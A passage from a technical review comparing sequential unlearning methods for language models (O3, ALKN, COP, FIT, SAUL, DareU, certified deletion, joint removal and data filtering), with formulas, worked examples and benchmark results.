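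With O3, false triggers would come mainly from the detector. A harmless question about an influenza vaccine might resemble the removed virology material closely enough to trigger a refusal. Later comparisons of O3 with other methods measured average utility and didn't test harmless questions containing suspect words. The original weights also still contain all the knowledge O3 is meant to remove, so O3 can't protect a model if the developer publishes its weights.

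### Changing different weights each time

Wuerkaixi and colleagues designed ALKN (Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation) to prevent the overshooting they blame for cascading degradation. It modifies the training step of the task-vector method, which trains a copy of the model further on the forget set and then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original model.

It trains less hard on answers the model has already half forgotten. Each token's loss gets the weight

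$$\tilde{y} = \sigma\left(k(p - 1)\right)$$

where $p$ is the token's probability before the removal starts, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $k$ is a constant. With $k = 5$, a token at 0.95 gets a weight of 0.44 and a token at 0.50 gets only 0.08. The copy therefore learns less about the half-forgotten answer, and the developer has less to subtract.

ALKN also restricts which weights can change. It keeps a running score for every weight and blocks those with low scores, blocking more as training goes on. It lowers the scores of weights that earlier removals used, and if those weights are still available, it gives them a lower learning rate.

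The scores should also favour weights that can change without harming retained knowledge, but the formula in the paper seems to do the opposite. Let $G_u$ and $G_r$ be the gradients of the ordinary loss on the forget set and the retain set. Training the copy moves its weights along $-G_u$, so subtracting the change moves the model along $+G_u$. This raises the loss on the retain set wherever $G_u$ and $G_r$ have the same sign. The printed formula adds $G_u G_r$ to the score, which favours those weights, but the paper's stated objective requires subtracting it. The plus sign may be a printing error, but reimplementing the method from the formula could give much worse results.

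In their own test of ALKN, Wuerkaixi and colleagues had Phi-1.5 forget TOFU authors in five requests of four authors each. Utility fell from 0.524 to 0.453 with ALKN, compared with 0.296 for the plain task-vector method and 0.184 for NPO with retain training. ALKN kept 87 per cent of the original utility, although the paper's introduction gives a figure of over 95. The losses shrank to about 1 per cent at each of the last two requests, so they did not cascade. Without the softer loss, utility ended at 0.335, but that version also forgot more, with a word overlap of 0.23 compared with 0.33. The researchers did not report a test for trigger words.

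### Protecting what earlier removals changed

Continual Orthogonal Projection (COP), which Belieni and colleagues introduced in October 2026, applies their condition that a new update should not disturb earlier forget objectives. Checking this condition directly would require the old forget sets, so COP instead stores a compressed record of the inputs each layer received when the model processed those sets.

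The method relies on a simple property of a layer that computes $W\mathbf{x}$. If an update $\Delta W$ satisfies $\Delta W\mathbf{x} = 0$, the layer responds to the input $\mathbf{x}$ exactly as before. COP collects the main directions of the old inputs as the columns of a matrix $V$, and removes the part of each new gradient $G$ that acts on them:

$$\tilde{G} = G\,(I - VV^\top)$$

For example, suppose an old input lies along $(0.6, 0.8)$ and one row of the new gradient is $(1, 2)$. Their inner product is 2.2, so COP subtracts $2.2 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (1.32, 1.76)$. The resulting row, $(-0.32, 0.24)$, is orthogonal to the old input. COP also projects the retain term's gradient, because training on retained texts could otherwise bring removed knowledge back.

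After each request, COP runs the new forget set through the model, finds the main input directions that $V$ doesn't yet cover, and adds them to $V$, up to a fixed limit. The experiments set this limit at 256 directions per layer for each request. In a layer with 2,048 inputs, eight requests that each reached the limit would use up every direction, and the layer could no longer change. Storing fewer directions per request delays this but protects earlier removals less well.

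Belieni and colleagues prove that the model's output on an old example stays exactly the same if all of the example's layer inputs lie in the protected directions and only projected linear weights change. The first layer then gives the same output as before, so the second layer gets the same input, and so on to the end of the network. Their experiments only approximate these conditions, because they compress the inputs, use an optimiser that alters the update after the projection, and leave some weights unprojected.

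The experiments used five unlearning requests on TOFU with a 1-billion-parameter Llama, and five on RWKU, a benchmark about real people, with a 3-billion-parameter Llama. Exact memorisation in the table is the share of an answer's tokens that the model predicts correctly given the preceding tokens.

| After five requests | TOFU, word overlap | TOFU, exact memorisation | TOFU, utility | RWKU, word overlap | RWKU, utility |
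|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.599 | 0.72 | 0.497 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.159 | 0.02 | 0.366 |
| Gradient ascent + COP | 0.34 | 0.63 | 0.461 | 0.15 | 0.485 |
| NPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 0.496 | 0.12 | 0.603 |
| NPO + COP | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.532 | 0.04 | 0.605 |
| O3 | 0.30 | 0.84 | 0.576 | 0.03 | 0.062 |
| ALKN | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.004 | 0.32 | 0.156 |

Gradient ascent on TOFU gives the clearest evidence for COP. The versions with and without COP were almost identical after the first request, when COP has nothing to protect, and diverged only later. The NPO results on RWKU are harder to interpret. After the first request, word overlap was already 0.04 with COP and 0.28 without it. COP's projection can't have caused that difference, so it must come mostly from the separately tuned settings. Utility on RWKU also rises above the original model's because the retain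 set contains some of the questions used to measure it.

Belieni and colleagues conclude that neither O3 nor ALKN maintains both forgetting and utility as requests accumulate. On TOFU, O3 preserved utility but could still complete most of the removed answers when given their opening words. On RWKU, it forgot well but lost most of its utility. A detector that can't distinguish questions about removed people from questions about retained ones would produce that result, since both sets are short questions about famous people. ALKN collapsed on TOFU within three requests.

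ALKN and O3 did far better in the tests of FIT by Xu and colleagues. With Llama-3-8B, ALKN's utility score fell from 0.80 after 60 requests to 0.62 after 300, and O3's fell from 0.90 to 0.63. The two groups used different models, texts and utility scores, and small models may be easier to damage. TOFU's harmonic mean may also exaggerate ALKN's collapse. COP's own results come from only one random seed, five requests and models of up to 3 billion parameters.

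Nobody has shown that COP helps against spurious associations, and it might preserve them. The projection is designed to keep the model's responses to forget-set text unchanged, including any nonsense the first removal makes it produce when a certain name appears. It also prevents later retain training from repairing those responses along the directions it blocks. Asking the model harmless questions containing the name, with and without COP, would show whether this happens.

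### Choosing a method for each request

FIT, which Xu and colleagues tested on up to 300 requests, adjusts the training to the request.

FIT begins by filtering out repetition. Requests often share ordinary wording, and Xu and colleagues argue that removing it repeatedly drives the probabilities of common tokens towards zero. FIT cuts each request into chunks and compares them with everything removed so far. If a chunk is very similar to earlier material, FIT measures how much the model's loss on the request changes without it, and drops the chunk if the change is small. The loss check is meant to stop the filter from treating "My name is Bob" as a repeat of "My name is Alice".

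FIT then measures how sensitive the model's loss is to small changes in the request's input representations. If the sensitivity is low, it trains on random labels; if moderate, it uses NPO; and if high, it uses NPO with a KL retain term. Finally, it switches off each layer in turn and updates only the quarter of the layers whose absence changes the loss most.

FIT scored 0.71 for utility on Llama-3-8B after 300 removal requests. The model's MMLU accuracy was then 65.6 per cent, compared with 66.0 for a model trained only on the retained texts. Most of the utility loss came in the first 120 requests. ALKN and O3 scored slightly higher than FIT after 120 requests, but both had fallen below it by 180. Qwen3-14B also kept its MMLU accuracy, but it scored 74.3 per cent on school arithmetic, ten points below the comparison model.

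Choosing among several training methods mattered most. Without that step, Llama's final utility was 0.07, compared with 0.48 without the choice of layers and 0.63 without the filter. The filter also requires access to earlier forget sets, or at least to numerical summaries of them. A developer who has promised to delete that material may not be allowed to keep either.

The filter might prevent some false triggers by reducing how much repeated unlearning affects ordinary words. Xu and colleagues measured forgetting, utility and recovery after further training, but did not report testing the model on harmless questions that contain words from the removed texts.

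### Stopping at a threshold

Removing half-forgotten material does extra harm partly because training keeps pushing after the model has forgotten enough. Choi, Yang and Park (2026), in *SAUL*, make the stopping point explicit. They minimise the loss on the retain set, $\mathcal{L}_r$, while requiring the ordinary loss on the forget set, $\mathcal{L}_f$, to reach a threshold:

$$\min_\theta \mathcal{L}_r(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathcal{L}_f(\theta) \geq \alpha$$

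A multiplier $\lambda$ controls the forgetting pressure. At each step it becomes

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; \lambda + \mu(\alpha - \mathcal{L}_f)\right)$$

where $\mu$ sets how quickly it reacts. Suppose $\alpha = 5$, $\mu = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 1$. If the forget loss is only 2, the multiplier rises to 2.5. If the loss then reaches 6 and stays there, the multiplier falls by 0.5 per step and reaches zero after five steps. The forgetting update then stops, and only the retain training continues. SAUL also trains the model so that small changes to its weights do not easily restore the removed material or harm the retained material.

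Choi and colleagues removed 1 per cent of TOFU from a 1-billion-parameter Llama and had a GPT model judge the answers. The combined score for knowledge the model should keep was 81.9 before unlearning, 72.8 after SAUL, and 57.3 after SAUL without its threshold. The largest difference was on real authors, where accuracy was 71.4 per cent with the threshold and 41.4 per cent without it. Adding a threshold to three other methods raised their combined scores by 2 to 5 points.

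SAUL lowered Zephyr's scores on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, almost to chance, but it also reduced MMLU from 58.1 to 54.2 per cent. BLUR, an existing method without a threshold, achieved almost the same result, with MMLU at 54.0 per cent.

The main experiments involve only single removals. In a sequence of removals, a threshold should reduce overshooting, because a target already half forgotten starts closer to $\alpha$. But it would not protect earlier removals, since later training on the retain set could restore the removed knowledge. And because the constraint applies to the average loss, a few answers with extremely high loss could satisfy it while others remain intact.

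Choi and colleagues did not test SAUL for trigger words. Testing it with the harmless "Challenger" questions would be informative, because PDU, another constrained method, passed that test but forgets less thoroughly than SAUL.

### Rewarding answers that don't come from the removed data

Unlearning methods that only lower the probability of the old answer can leave a model producing gibberish. DareU, which Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) introduce in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning*, instead rewards the model for new answers that seem not to come from the removed data. It first trains a small language model as a classifier to identify which data owner's texts an answer resembles. The main model then answers questions from the forget set and receives a higher reward when the classifier gives a lower probability to the owner who asked for deletion. A separate training term keeps the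 main model's predictions on retained texts close to those of the original model.

One TOFU question asks which of an invented author's books best reflects the father's work as a radiologist. The classifier gave the original, correct answer a score of 0.9998. It gave 0.28 to a gibberish answer that repeated "keen", and 0.006 to the answer from a retrained model, which invented a book called "The X-Ray of Shadows". The reward is therefore higher for a fluent, unrelated answer than for gibberish, whereas gradient ascent would favour the gibberish.

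After removing a tenth of TOFU from Llama-2-7B, DareU produced gibberish on 4 per cent of the forget-set questions, compared with 24 per cent for NPO and 100 per cent for gradient ascent. Word overlap with the removed answers was 0.41, close to the retrained model's 0.38. On retained questions it was 0.80, compared with 0.92 for the retrained model and 0.32 for NPO. DareU took 471 seconds, about three and a half times as long as NPO, while retraining took 1,224 seconds. (Retraining here means repeating only the final fine-tuning.)

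Lu and colleagues also removed the same 400 questions in five rounds of 80. They report that forgetting stayed close to the retrained model's in every round, while overlap on the retained questions remained decent. This is encouraging, but five rounds are too few to rule out a later collapse. In a longer sequence, the developer would also have to either keep the classifier, which was trained on the data that people want deleted, or train a new one for each round.

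DareU could create a different kind of spurious association. An answer scores well if it resembles another owner's texts, so the model could learn to attribute a retained author's biography to a forgotten author. The researchers counted gibberish only on forget-set questions, and their other tests don't show whether such mix-ups occur or whether the forgotten names disrupt answers to harmless questions.

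### Guarantees for a sequence of deletions

None of these methods comes with a general guarantee about the finished model. *Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees* (Benarroch, Atif and Cappé, 2026) offers one for much simpler models. Proving that an unlearned model is nearly indistinguishable from one retrained without any of the deleted data takes more noise or computation with every deletion, because the retrained model's training set differs more and more from the original.

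Their alternative criterion is whether the model would have been nearly the same if the latest group of records had never been in the training data. The comparison model goes through all the earlier deletions in the same way, so the algorithm only has to hide the latest group's influence. After each deletion, it runs $K$ training steps on the remaining data and adds random noise at each step.

The proof requires the training loss to be smooth and strongly convex, which means it has a single lowest point and curves upwards in every direction by at least a fixed amount. Each gradient step then shrinks the distance between any two models by a factor $c < 1$. Each new deletion takes $K$ steps, so it multiplies an old deletion's contribution to the bound on lost performance by $c^K$. If each deletion adds at most 1 unit of damage and $c^K = 0.5$, the total never exceeds 2, however long the sequence.

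One study tested a logistic classifier of handwritten digits that used features from a frozen image network. Accuracy was 88.4 per cent before any deletion. After 100 users had left, it averaged 87.4 per cent with 51 steps per deletion and 81.0 per cent with five. Retraining took 200 steps each time.

The proof does not apply to training the weights of a large language model, because the loss is not convex and two copies can drift apart during training. Benarroch and colleagues leave non-convex models to future work. They also assume that the requests are independent and that the operator withdraws each old model when it releases a new one. A follow-up request is not independent if it was made because testers found another route to the same hazardous knowledge. In an attack on the digit classifier, splitting one user's records into eight separately certified requests revealed about three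 times as much as the certificate allowed.

If someone extended the guarantee to language models, it would also limit spurious associations. The comparison model was never trained on the latest group, so a trigger created by removing that group would be a difference between the two models. At the level used in the main experiments, the guarantee limits the probability of any behaviour to at most about 1.65 times its probability in the comparison model, plus a tiny constant. Nobody has tested this for trigger words, which have no clear equivalent in a digit classifier.

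### Removing everything together

A developer can avoid sequential damage by keeping the original model and all the forget sets. When a new request arrives, the developer goes back to the original model and removes the old and new material in one run, so no removal acts on a model that an earlier one has damaged. The results of Wuerkaixi and colleagues favour this policy, although the evidence is mixed.

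The amount of computation grows quickly if every request triggers a new run from the original model. Suppose a run's time is proportional to the size of its forget set, and 300 equally sized requests arrive over a year. Handling them one after another takes 300 units of work. Restarting from the original model each time, with all requests so far, takes $1 + 2 + \ldots + 300 = 45{,}150$ units. If the developer instead collects 25 requests a month and runs one joint removal of all requests so far, the total is $25 + 50 + \ldots + 300 = 1{,}950$ units, but people wait up to a month for a deletion to take effect.

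Joint runs, which unlearn all the accumulated requests together from the original model, require the developer to keep that model and the forget sets. The extra copy of the model takes little space compared with everything else a developer stores, but keeping it and the forget sets may defeat the purpose of a privacy request, because the developer still holds the data it was asked to remove. For hazardous knowledge, the developer can keep the original secure and release only the unlearned version. Joint runs done monthly or less often therefore suit hazardous knowledge better than personal data.

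Joint removal doesn't prevent the damage a single run can cause. In the *MUSE* experiments, utility fell as the forget set grew, and the experiments that found trigger words each involved only one removal. A joint forget set contains all the potential trigger words, but no experiment has compared how many become triggers after joint removal with how many do after sequential removal.

### Filtering the data before training

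If developers leave hazardous texts out of the original training data, they don't have to edit the model later to remove what it learned from them. This may work better for some subjects than for others, since a model that is good at programming can probably work out many computer attacks without having read about them.

For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without texts related to biological threats. Filtering out these texts greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the subject without measurable harm to unrelated abilities. The filtered models also resisted further training on up to 300 million tokens of biothreat text, whereas a model unlearned with RMU can recover much of its knowledge from a few samples. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the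 prompt, for example from a search tool.

Filtering training data requires the developer to know what to exclude before an expensive training run. The developer may still need unlearning later to handle a deletion request or a hazard that testers discover in the finished model. A filter that is too broad also removes harmless texts, so the model may lack related knowledge from the start.

False triggers should be less likely with filtering the training data, because no training step pushes the model away from its normal response to a hazardous word. Nobody appears to have tested this directly. Researchers could do so by asking the filtered and unfiltered models from a study like *Deep Ignorance* the same harmless questions, with and without a pathogen's name.
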